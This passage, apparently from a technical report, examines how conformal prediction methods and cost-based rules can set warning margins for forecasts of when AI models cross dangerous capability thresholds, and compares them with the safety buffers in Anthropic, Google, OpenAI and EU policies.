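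Here each biology error gets a weight of 2.4 (50% divided by 21%) and each cyber error 0.63. The new forecast gets the same weight as past errors in its field. A biology forecast then holds 11% of the total weight, so there is again no finite 90% margin, while a cyber forecast holds 3%. The guarantee applies to the average over the new mix of forecasts, not to each field separately.

Uneven weights also make the record less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb that estimates the effective number of errors as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For this record, the effective number is 12.6 instead of 19.

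"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aerofoils, using test cases deliberately chosen to have a different mix of conditions. Ordinary 90% intervals covered only 82.2% of these cases, while weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The exact weights were known because the shift was created for the experiment, but a developer would have to estimate them.

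The theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and errors stays the same. If biology forecasts used to be three months late on average and are now nine months late, reweighting the old errors doesn't correct for that. The theorem also requires every kind of input in future forecasts to have been possible in past ones. This condition fails when the next model has more training compute than any model in the record. There are then no errors from models that large to reweight, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by their past share, which is zero.

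The method also needs a much larger record of errors even before it fails completely. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one kind of input has become about 21 times as common. A typical bound on coverage for an individual record is then only as strong as it would be for a record 21 times smaller. A thousand errors would count as 48, and 19 would count as less than one.

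A developer can partly avoid the problem by recording how far each forecast extrapolated instead of how large the model was. Bryant and Liu calibrate their predictions of large training runs on errors from earlier predictions of the same kind. If past forecasts were for models with three to ten times the compute of any earlier model, a new tenfold extrapolation is within the record's range. The developer must still assume that a tenfold step from today's largest model is no harder to predict than earlier tenfold steps.

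Such steps can't be too long. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often the model trained with the most would solve benchmark problems. The forecasts were useful only if at least one of those models had about a hundredth of the target model's compute or more, or about a thirtieth when forecasting the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows a hundredfold in just under three years and thirtyfold in just over two.

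*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from only 40 data points, taken from a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4. Its method produced a band that contained the observations well outside that range. However, AI capabilities may not continue as smoothly as a cubic curve, because a new training method can raise them suddenly.

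### Adjusting the miss rate after every forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the drift. They change the miss rate used to calculate the next margin according to whether the last one was long enough:

next rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target miss rate and γ is a step size. The miss is 1 if the crossing came before the warning date and 0 otherwise.

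With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each success raises the rate by half a percentage point and each miss lowers it by 4.5 points. Suppose the developer starts at 10% and keeps using the record of 19 errors. One miss lowers the rate to 5.5%, which lengthens the margin from 20 months to 26. A second miss in a row lowers it to 1%, and 19 errors are too few to give a finite margin at that rate. The developer then needs eight successes to get a finite margin again.

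Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T forecasts differs from the target by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. With the same step and a starting rate of 0.1, this is 0.95 after 20 forecasts. That bound is useless, because it allows a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. After 200 forecasts it is 0.095, so the miss rate could still be as high as 19.5%. Collecting 200 outcomes at four crossings a year would take 50 years.

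A larger step improves the bound but makes the margins erratic. With γ = 0.5, the bound after 20 forecasts is 0.14, but one miss would lower the rate from 10% to −35%. The developer would then need to have safeguards ready immediately for at least the next seven forecasts.

Gibbs and Candès developed the method for data that arrive much more often. They used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices from 1,250 trading days of past errors, and it kept coverage near 90% even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the method to bound short-term coverage without knowing the size of the shift in advance. These bounds require the margin to change fairly smoothly with the miss rate, but with 19 errors the margin jumps from 20 months to 26 and then to infinity.

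The developer may also have to wait a year or more after a forecast to learn whether the margin was long enough, because that is known only when the crossing happens or the warning date passes, whichever comes first. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) adapts this kind of method to longer horizons by using only the outcomes known at each update, but this doesn't shorten the delay. In the back-test on METR's time horizons, the first miss was discovered in December 2024, after the forecaster had already made the next three forecasts that missed.

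Developers may never detect some misses. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that when some outcomes are never observed, the observed data can't bound the number of misses among them. If a model crosses a threshold before the warning date and no test detects it, the developer will record a success and shorten its next margin.

### Why a long-run average is weak protection

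Even a tight bound on the average miss rate would be a poor guarantee for dangerous capabilities. The average gives a late warning about biological weapons the same weight as one about a minor coding skill, and nine successes after a miss bring it back to 10%. The method also lengthens the margin only after a miss. An electricity company can recover from a bad forecast and do better the next day, but if one miss could be catastrophic, the developer needs the next margin to be long enough, because later successes can't undo the harm.

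*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) distinguishes average coverage over a period from coverage at each time. Coverage at each time is a stronger guarantee but needs assumptions about the data. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a method can reach the right long-run average without using any information about the data. For instance, a developer could always keep safeguards ready for nine out of ten thresholds and never prepare for the tenth. Its miss rate would be at most 10%, however dangerous the tenth was.

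### Using the trend and the accumulated misses

Conformal PID control, a method from Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, is based on the controllers that keep a machine at a set temperature or speed. Its three parts respond to the latest miss, the accumulated misses and the expected trend.

The first part adjusts the margin directly, in months. For a 10% target miss rate, the developer adds 0.9 of a step after each miss and subtracts 0.1 of a step after each success. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the largest recent error, which would be 2.6 months for the 19-error record. A miss would then lengthen the margin by 2.3 months, and a success would shorten it by about a week. The margin never jumps to infinity, but it responds slowly. Even if no error ever exceeds 26 months in either direction, the miss rate over the first 20 forecasts is only guaranteed to be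 within 55 percentage points of the target.

The second part makes a larger correction when misses have accumulated beyond the target. The third uses a separate model to predict the next error, so it can lengthen the margin before a miss occurs.

This last part helped with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official 80% intervals missed the true number in eight weeks out of ten. The PID version missed it in three, because its error model had learned from similar mistakes in other states. An AI developer could try using recent errors on ordinary benchmarks to adjust its margins for hazardous capabilities. But the states had the same wave at about the same time, whereas performance on coding benchmarks and in laboratory biology may not improve together.

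### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

A developer can also decide how much the errors might change and set a margin long enough for any change up to that size. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes the change with two numbers, e and s. Every error can move by up to e months, and a share s of the errors can take any value.

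Replacing 5% of the errors can reduce the chance that the next one is below a given value by at most five percentage points. The developer compensates by using a higher rank and then adds the e months:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + s)⌉, margin = lateness at rank k + e

With 19 errors, each extra 5% of replaced errors raises the rank by one. The table shows the result for e = 0.

| Share of errors that can change arbitrarily | 80% margin | 90% margin |
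|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 months | 20 months |
| 5% | 17 months | 26 months |
| 10% | 20 months | None |
| 15% | 26 months | None |
| 20% | None | None |

The margin becomes infinite once s reaches the miss rate, because all the replaced errors could be enormous. Just below that point, a finite margin requires a very long record. For example, a 90% margin that allows for a 9% share needs 99 errors.

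The numbers e and s suit different kinds of drift. If every error grows by six months, setting e to 6 adds only six months to the margin. For errors as spread out as those in this record, describing the same change with s alone would require setting s to about 28%, which rules out a finite margin even at 80% coverage. The share s is more useful for an occasional surprise unlike anything in the record.

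*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures shift by how much the probabilities of different errors change. It finds that the developer only has to use a higher quantile of the old errors, and that the new quantile level doesn't depend on the shape of their distribution. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the quantile level rises by exactly the assumed share, as in the table. But the measures in *Robust Validation* exclude errors of a size that was impossible before, so they suit a change in the mix of known errors better than a new kind of error.

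Someone still has to choose how large a shift to allow for. Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding the groups of past cases with the largest errors and allowing for enough shift to cover them, since future data may differ as much as the existing groups do. They call this well-motivated but heuristic. In the back-test, the average lateness rose from −0.8 months for the first three forecasts to 6.8 months for the last nine. A developer that wants to be ready for another rise of that size would set e to about eight months.

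A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose a small shift. A regulator could set the size of the shift or require the developer to publish the margin for several sizes, as in the table. Without a rule like this, a developer could choose almost any margin and still claim 90% coverage.

### Planning for a specific scenario

A scenario margin is the time between the forecast crossing date and the date the crossing would happen if a particular assumption were true. To calculate it, the developer needs a forecast and an assumption, such as a doubling of the growth rate, but no record of past errors.

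If the forecast wait is W months and growth doubles after t months, the remaining W − t months of progress take half as long, so the margin is (W − t)/2 months. A sudden jump worth six months of progress requires a six-month margin for any forecast wait longer than six months. If the growth rate rises continuously and doubles every year, the wait shortens to 12 × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / 12) months.

| Scenario | Margin for a 12-month forecast | 24-month forecast | 48-month forecast |
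|---|---|---|---|
| Growth doubles today | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Growth doubles in six months | 3 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| Growth rises continuously, doubling every year | 2.9 months | 8.9 months | 25.0 months |
| Sudden jump worth six months of progress | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

A doubling of the growth rate is not an extreme assumption, since growth on Epoch AI's capability scale rose 1.95-fold in April 2024. The ratio method, applied to the earlier record of nine forecasts, already halves the forecast wait, so its margin covers a doubling. Halving the wait again would cover a fourfold increase.

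A margin based on a scenario has a stated coverage only if someone assigns the scenario a probability. Suppose a developer uses the 14-month margin from the 19-error record for a crossing forecast to happen in 24 months. That margin was too short for three of the 19 past errors, or 16%. If growth doubled, halving every actual wait, the margin would be too short for 11 of the 19, or 58%. With a 25% chance of a doubling, the overall miss rate is about 26%. The 25% is a judgement that other people can see and dispute.

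Developers with short records should probably calculate both kinds of margin and use the longer one, because past errors can reveal a consistent bias that nobody thought to include in a scenario, while a scenario can cover a change that has not happened yet, such as a model larger than any in the record.

### Which repair suits which failure

| Failure | Most suitable repair | What it assumes | Cost with few errors |
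|---|---|---|---|
| Errors drift gradually | Weight recent errors more | Recent errors resemble the next one | Rules out a finite 90% margin if weights fall 10% per step |
| Errors changed at a known date | Drop the older errors | Errors since then are exchangeable | Needs nine new errors for 90% coverage |
| The mix of fields changes | Weight errors by the new mix | Errors within each field stay the same | Longest margins for the rarest fields |
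| The next model is larger than any in the record | Record errors by size of extrapolation, and add a scenario margin | New steps are as predictable as old ones, and the scenario is severe enough | Few past forecasts extrapolated as far |
| Errors may change by a limited amount | Raise the rank and add months | Someone can set the limit | No finite margin once the share of replaced errors reaches the miss rate |
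| Errors keep changing, but outcomes are frequent and single misses are tolerable | Adaptive conformal inference or PID control | The long-run average is what matters | No useful guarantee for decades |
| Growth may speed up in a way the record doesn't include | Scenario margin | The scenario is severe enough | None, but no stated coverage either |

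## Choosing the coverage level

A developer that insists on 100% coverage must have all its safeguards ready today, so its warning dates don't help it decide which to build first. With no margin, the dates are easier to plan around, but the safeguards would have been late for 15 of the 19 forecasts in the earlier record. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that standard conformal methods offer no principled way to choose a miss rate between these extremes. The developer has to derive it from how bad being late would be compared with being early.

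### The cost rule

Suppose each month that safeguards are ready before the crossing costs 1 unit, and each month of unprotected exposure after it costs r units. Now lengthen the margin by a month. If the margin was already long enough, the developer pays for one more early month. If it was too short, the developer avoids a month of exposure. With coverage c, the expected extra cost is c and the expected saving is r(1 − c). A longer margin is worthwhile until the two are equal:

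c = r(1 − c), so c = r / (1 + r)

Minimising the pinball loss with weights r and 1 gives the same answer. The table shows the rule applied to the record of 19 past forecast errors, and its last two columns are averages over those forecasts.

| r | Best coverage | Margin | Time ready early | Time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 14 months | 8.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 9 | 90% | 20 months | 13.3 months | 0.3 months |
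| 19 | 95% | 26 months | 19.0 months | 0 |
| 99 | 99% | None | – | – |

A developer that chose the margin with the lowest loss on its past errors would choose 26 months for r = 99 too, because no past error was larger. But that margin has only 95% coverage.

To estimate r, a developer might start by estimating that early safeguards cost $2 million a month in staff, computing power and lost customers. If each month of exposure carries a 0.1% chance of an attack that does $18 billion of damage, the expected cost of that month is $18 million, so r is 9. These figures are invented, and the cost of exposure would be very hard to estimate. It is easier to start from a coverage level and work out the r it implies. A developer that chooses 80% coverage is treating a month of exposure as only four times as costly as a month of early safeguards, and a regulator can ask whether the developer believes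 that.

Small errors in estimating r make little difference, but greatly underestimating r is much worse than greatly overestimating it. If r is 9, the 20-month margin has an average loss of 16.2 units per past forecast, compared with 18.1 for the 14-month margin and 19.0 for the 26-month margin. If r is 99, the average loss rises to 117.5 units for the 14-month margin but stays at 19.0 for the 26-month margin. A developer that is very unsure of r should therefore choose a higher coverage level.

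It should also fix r before it computes any margins. Otherwise it can pick whichever coverage gives a convenient date, and the ordinary guarantee no longer holds. *Adaptive Coverage Policies* uses a different statistic, the e-value, which stays valid when someone chooses the miss rate afterwards.

### Costs that are not proportional to time

The rule assumes that two months of exposure cause twice as much harm as one. This assumption fails for model theft, because better security doesn't help once an attacker has a copy, so a week of exposure could cause as much harm as a year.

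If every miss is equally bad, however large the error, the developer has to weigh one miss against the early months added by preventing it. Lengthening the margin from 17 months to 20 adds three months for each of the 17 past forecasts it already covers, or 51 early months in total, and prevents one miss. Going from 20 to 26 adds 108 early months and prevents one more. The 20-month margin is therefore best if a miss is between 51 and 108 times as bad as an early month. In this case, the best margin depends on how far apart the largest errors are, which the formula r/(1 + r) leaves out.

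The cost of being early can be uneven too. If most of the expense is building a safeguard that the developer will eventually need anyway, having it ready early adds little cost, and r is higher than it looks. Once the margin is longer than the forecast wait, lengthening it further has no effect, because the developer can't be ready before today.

### Losses that nobody can price

Rare misses can dominate the expected cost even at high coverage. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out the largest expected loss that is possible when all anyone knows is the coverage. A prediction set is the range of outcomes that a conformal method treats as plausible, which here means every crossing date from the warning date onwards. If the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside it, the largest expected loss is:

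worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The table compares two invented plans at 90% coverage, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Worst loss inside | Worst loss outside | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready by the warning date | 50 | 10,000 | 1,045 |
| The same, plus an emergency shutdown procedure ready now | 60 | 2,000 | 254 |

The second plan is much better by this measure, although its loss is higher whenever the margin is long enough. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) instead seek the best result that the decision-maker can count on with probability 1 − α. They prove that the right choice is then the action with the best worst case inside the prediction set. Here that is the first plan, with a worst-case loss of 50 compared with 60 for the second. Their rule may suit someone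 who can accept the losses in the remaining 10% of cases, but those losses are the reason for having a margin on hazardous capabilities.

If nobody can bound the loss outside the set, the largest expected loss is infinite at any coverage below 100%. The developer can still limit the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose one miss in 50 would lead to a catastrophe, an assumption someone would have to justify, and a regulator accepts a risk of one in 1,000 for each threshold. The miss rate can then be at most 5%, which gives the 26-month margin. If the regulator accepts only one in 10,000, the miss rate can be at most 0.5%, and the developer would need 199 past errors.

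### What average coverage hides

Coverage is an average over all forecasts, so a 90% margin can be too short for every biological threshold and still meet its guarantee, provided that those thresholds make up no more than a tenth of the forecasts. More generally, if the allowed miss rate is α and one kind of threshold makes up a share δ of all forecasts, the miss rate for that kind can be as high as α/δ. With a 90% margin, a field that accounts for four of every 19 forecasts could have a miss rate of almost half.

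Average coverage places some limit on how bad individual cases can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that if the average miss rate is α, at least a share 1 − δ of cases must have coverage of 1 − α/δ or more. With a 10% miss rate and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of cases have coverage of 50% or better. But the same formula guarantees no coverage for the worst-served tenth of cases.

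The problem arises even without an extreme group. Suppose half of all forecasts are easy and half are hard, with errors normally distributed around zero and standard deviations of 3 and 12 months. A single 90% margin is about 10 months, which covers nearly every easy forecast but only 80% of the hard ones. Separate 90% margins would be about 4 months for the easy forecasts and 15 for the hard ones. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) shows that pooling such errors causes a loss that more data can't reduce. On a standard score for probability forecasts, this loss equals the information about error size that the forecaster had but didn't use. Margins that depend on the forecast horizon use some of this information.

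### Why no method can cover every case

Ideally, each threshold would have 90% coverage given everything known about it, such as its field, its horizon and the compute involved. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this from a finite record and still give useful intervals. Vovk shows that intervals with this guarantee would have to be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

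The reason is that a finite record contains no other case exactly like the new one. Two worlds could differ only for thresholds whose compute requirement falls in a very narrow range. In one, forecasts for those thresholds are about as late as any others, and in the other they are ten years late. A record of 19 errors would almost certainly include none from that range, so it would give the same margin in both worlds. To be safe in the second world, the margin would have to be enormous in both. For a warning date, that means being ready today, as Candès, Lei and Ren also found for survival times.

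A developer might instead ask for a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of forecasts. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove that this is hardly any easier if any group can be chosen. No method does essentially better than ordinary average coverage at a level of 1 − αδ. Here that level is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%, which requires 99 past errors instead of nine.

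### Separate records and what they cost

These results don't apply when the developer names a few groups in advance. Vovk proves that the guarantee holds within every group if the developer ranks each new error only against past errors from the same group. The developer can then choose a different coverage level for each one. It might use r = 19 for biology and r = 4 for a threshold where a miss would do less harm.

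Setting a separate margin for each domain requires more data. If four of the 19 past errors are about biology and 15 are about cyber attack, the biology errors support at most 80% coverage and the cyber errors at most about 94%. Reaching 90% coverage for biology would take five more biology errors, and at four usable crossings a year in the same proportions, the developer would wait about six years for them.

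Even then, forecast errors can differ within a field. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that men and women can have equal coverage overall but large gaps within occupations. In biology, forecasters were more than four years too late about a written virology test and more than four years too early about a laboratory trial. A margin based on a shared biology record could therefore cover every laboratory trial but none of the written tests.

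Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups. The developer calculates a margin for every large enough group that includes the new forecast, such as all forecasts, all biology forecasts and all forecasts more than 18 months ahead, and uses the longest margin. Each margin needs a slightly higher rank than usual. This method suits a developer that can't decide in advance which difference matters most, but the developer has too little data for many groups.

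The developer should probably start with records for biology and cyber attack, because the harm and the safeguards differ most between those fields. Until the biology record is long enough, the developer has to rely on a scenario margin or have the safeguards ready now.

### A warning system with few unsafe examples

Robotics researchers have the same shortage of dangerous examples. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, wanted a driver-warning system that would miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous situations. They already had software that predicts how nearby cars will move. From this they calculated a safety score, based on the predicted distance to the nearest car. The method then takes four steps:

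1. Collect past situations that turned out to be unsafe, and ignore the safe ones.
2. Find the safety score that the software would have predicted for each.
3. Rank the score of the new situation among them.
4. Issue a warning unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past unsafe ones.

If the new situation is unsafe, the ranking argument from split conformal prediction limits the chance of a missed warning. A 5% limit needs about 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough for good results. By their formula, a standard bound from statistical learning would need about 600 examples to establish the same limit with 95% confidence. That comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since Wilks's tolerance limits need only 59.

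They tested the system on two driving datasets, each with roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples. Missed warnings stayed within the limit, and on the dataset from Boston and Singapore, the system gave false alarms in well below 1% of safe situations. A second system warned when a robot was about to fail to pick up an object. It gave false alarms in 11% of safe cases with a 5% limit on misses, and in 4% with a 10% limit.

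Luo and colleagues then replaced the robot's safety score with random numbers. The limit on missed warnings still held, but the system gave false alarms in 90–95% of safe cases. A guarantee on misses therefore isn't evidence that the underlying forecast is good. Luo and colleagues also prove that, with T unsafe examples and a miss limit of ε, any warning system that uses only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With three examples and a 10% limit, that minimum is 60%.

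An AI developer could use the method before each training run, with past crossings as the unsafe examples and a predicted test score in place of the distance between cars. It would have far fewer examples than the driving datasets. Luo and colleagues give false alarms lower priority because an unnecessary warning may only be an inconvenience, but a developer that acts on one might pay for safeguards for a year before it needs them.

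The guarantee also applies to each warning separately, so several misses can happen together. Luo and colleagues explain that this matters little to a driver who is rarely in danger more than once, but more to a company with a large fleet. An AI developer is more like the company, because one unexpectedly capable model could cross the developer's biology, cyber and AI research thresholds before any of the three warning dates.

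### Limiting the expected exposure

Coverage treats a miss by a week and a miss by two years as equally bad. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, can limit the expected length of exposure instead. It needs a loss that never rises as the margin gets longer and that has a known maximum, B. The developer uses the shortest margin for which:

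(sum of past losses at that margin + B) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

Adding B treats the next loss as the worst possible, so the margin is at least as long as it would be if the developer knew the next loss and included it in the average. If the errors are exchangeable, the next loss is on average no larger than the others, so its expected value stays within the limit. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the ranking rule for split conformal prediction.

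For exposure, the time it takes to build the safeguards from nothing is a natural maximum, provided that the developer notices the crossing at once. With a lead time of 20 months, the 19-error record gives these margins:

| Limit on expected exposure | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months |
| 2 months | 14.3 months |
| 1.5 months | 18 months |
| 1 month | 26 months |
| Under 1 month | None |

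A shorter lead time lets the developer start later and reduces B. If the developer could build its safeguards in ten months, a 14-month margin would be enough to keep the expected exposure below 1.6 months.

The method can't put the same kind of limit on total cost, because total cost falls and then rises as the margin lengthens. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to the maximum. They suggest replacing each loss with the largest loss at that margin or any longer one. That works when the loss rises only slightly, but here the cost of early safeguards keeps growing, so the replacement would be the cost of the longest margin allowed. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes smoothing out the rises in the average loss instead of in each loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*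 (2026) bases its guarantee on stability, which means roughly that adding one more case barely changes the chosen setting. With 19 errors, one more case can change the margin by months, so it is simpler to limit the exposure and report the cost of early safeguards separately.

### Measuring whether a margin is useful

Two margins with the same coverage can differ greatly in usefulness. In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) studies classifiers that either commit to an answer or defer. Classifiers with similar coverage can differ in how often they commit and how often the answers they commit to are wrong. Zwart recommends settling on the rule first, then measuring such rates on separate data.

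For warning dates, the developer can report the median margin and the share of dates that have already passed. Suppose it has ten forecasts, with waits of 6, 9, 12, 16, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 and 60 months. Based on the earlier record of nine forecasts, it could use a fixed 15-month margin or a ratio margin of half the wait, each with a stated coverage of 90%.

| Measure | Fixed margin | Ratio margin |
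|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 15 months | 10.5 months |
| Warning dates already past | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Work already overdue, with a 4-month lead time | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Work already overdue, with a 20-month lead time | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The ratio margin looks clearly better unless the lead time is long. It cannot put a warning date in the past, so judging it only by the share of warning dates that fall in the past would overstate its usefulness. The developer should also count the safeguards for which work is already overdue.

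Ten forecasts give only a rough estimate of these shares. Even with 20, if five warning dates have passed, the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 9% to 49%.

The developer should estimate what false alarms cost as well as count them. With the 20-month margin, safeguards would have been ready an average of 13.3 months early across the 19 past forecasts. At the invented price of $2 million a month, that is about $27 million per threshold. The developer should multiply this by the number of thresholds it tracks, since a budget that can pay for one set of early safeguards may not pay for ten. If it can't afford them all, it should lower coverage for the thresholds where a miss would do the least harm, rather than by the same amount for every threshold.

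### When no finite margin exists

With 19 errors, the highest coverage level that gives a warning date is 95%, so a developer that needs 99% can't calculate one. By default, it should act as if a model had already crossed the threshold and get the safeguards ready now, rather than quietly falling back on 95%. Some company policies require much the same when tests can't rule a capability out, and Luo and colleagues' system similarly warns every time when it has too few unsafe examples. This is expensive, but if r is 99, the developer has already judged a month of exposure to be 99 times worse than a month of early safeguards.

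If the developer can't do that for every threshold, it can try to rely on shorter forecasts. A six-month forecast can't be more than six months late, and the developer learns the outcome sooner, so it can start building a track record earlier. But the forecast has to cover at least the lead time. A developer whose safeguards take 20 months to build could rely on short forecasts only if it did most of the work in advance and left just the last few months of it until a warning.

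The developer can also test more often and rely less on the forecast. With tests every three months and a four-month lead time for safeguards, a model could be unprotected for up to seven months after crossing the capability threshold, even if the tests work perfectly. Monthly tests and a one-month lead time would reduce that to two months. The developer can shorten the exposure further by pausing work on the model as soon as a test shows the crossing, but it can't undo harm done before the test. Frequent testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for a margin only where a short exposure is tolerable. For a model that an attacker could steal in a week, or a biological capability whose possible harm nobody can estimate, the safeguards need to be ready before the model crosses the threshold.

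## Comparing calibrated margins with the buffers in safety policies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all try to act before a model reaches a capability level they consider dangerous, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to do the same. None of them uses a record of past forecast errors to calculate the size of this buffer. Anthropic once specified a size for its buffer but withdrew the number after 13 months.

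### How Anthropic's sixfold buffer came and went

Anthropic wrote its first safety policy, which took effect in September 2023, to avoid accidentally training a model past a threshold. It wanted its tests to trigger when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold test interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

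If a test triggered before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to forecast each new model's capabilities before training, including the chance of reaching the next threshold. These forecasts were meant only to inform people such as executives and the board, and were not commitments.

The buffer depended on the pause, because a company that will reliably stop training just short of a threshold can build the safeguards while training is stopped. Its buffer can then be much shorter than its lead time, and it doesn't need to know the crossing date two years ahead. This is a real alternative to forecasting, provided the company does stop.

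Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature for confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead. It also found that one round of tests had finished three days late, a delay it could measure exactly, whereas it couldn't tell whether its buffer was sixfold. Anthropic thought this uncertainty posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

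Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required full testing once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one fully tested, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because frequent deadlines left its teams too little time to improve the tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could require the next test after a smaller increase in compute. Anthropic hoped to improve its "informal forecasts" of the next round's results until it could rely on them for judgements about risk, and scoring those forecasts against later results would show whether it had succeeded.

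Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the models' capabilities and safeguards and assesses whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight main claims, which use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". One limitation it lists is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

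Outsiders such as METR can dispute an argument like this. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but disagreed about how clearly the models were below the threshold. Still, nobody can check whether the events Anthropic calls "somewhat unlikely" happen as often as it expects unless the company attaches a probability to the phrase.

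Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. Under version 3.4, it commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

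The company has since paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures can keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives the company time to build safeguards against misuse by customers, but it doesn't protect a finished model from theft.

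### Alert thresholds at Google and OpenAI

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses "alert thresholds", each set to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer" but gives no number for it. If progress is too fast for the buffer, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

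When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan can include updating the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test was too easy, but a company under pressure to release could also do it to avoid acting on a warning, and Google gives no rule for how far the threshold may move. In the same situation, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to write new tests and go through its formal process for changing the policy before it could resume training.

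Google may also wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate which ones will be appropriate. A buffer that lasts until the next assessment won't help much if the safeguards then take a year to build.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure. The first version, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 revision sets "indicator thresholds" for automated tests. When a model passes one, an internal safety group decides whether to treat the model as having reached the capability threshold or to investigate further. The revision doesn't specify how far apart the indicator and capability thresholds should be, in either compute or months.

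### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter define "systemic risk tiers", which are mostly levels of model capability. Under Measure 1.1, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

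A probability distribution gives a warning date directly. If a company accepts a 10% miss rate, the warning date is the day by which it estimates a 10% chance of a crossing. The date's real coverage could still be far from 90%, because forecasters' stated confidence is often wrong. Neither Measure 1.1 nor Measure 4.1 requires anyone to score the estimates afterward.

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when the company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

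- the sources of risk, for example because capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because testers drew out too little of the model's ability, or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example because attackers get around them

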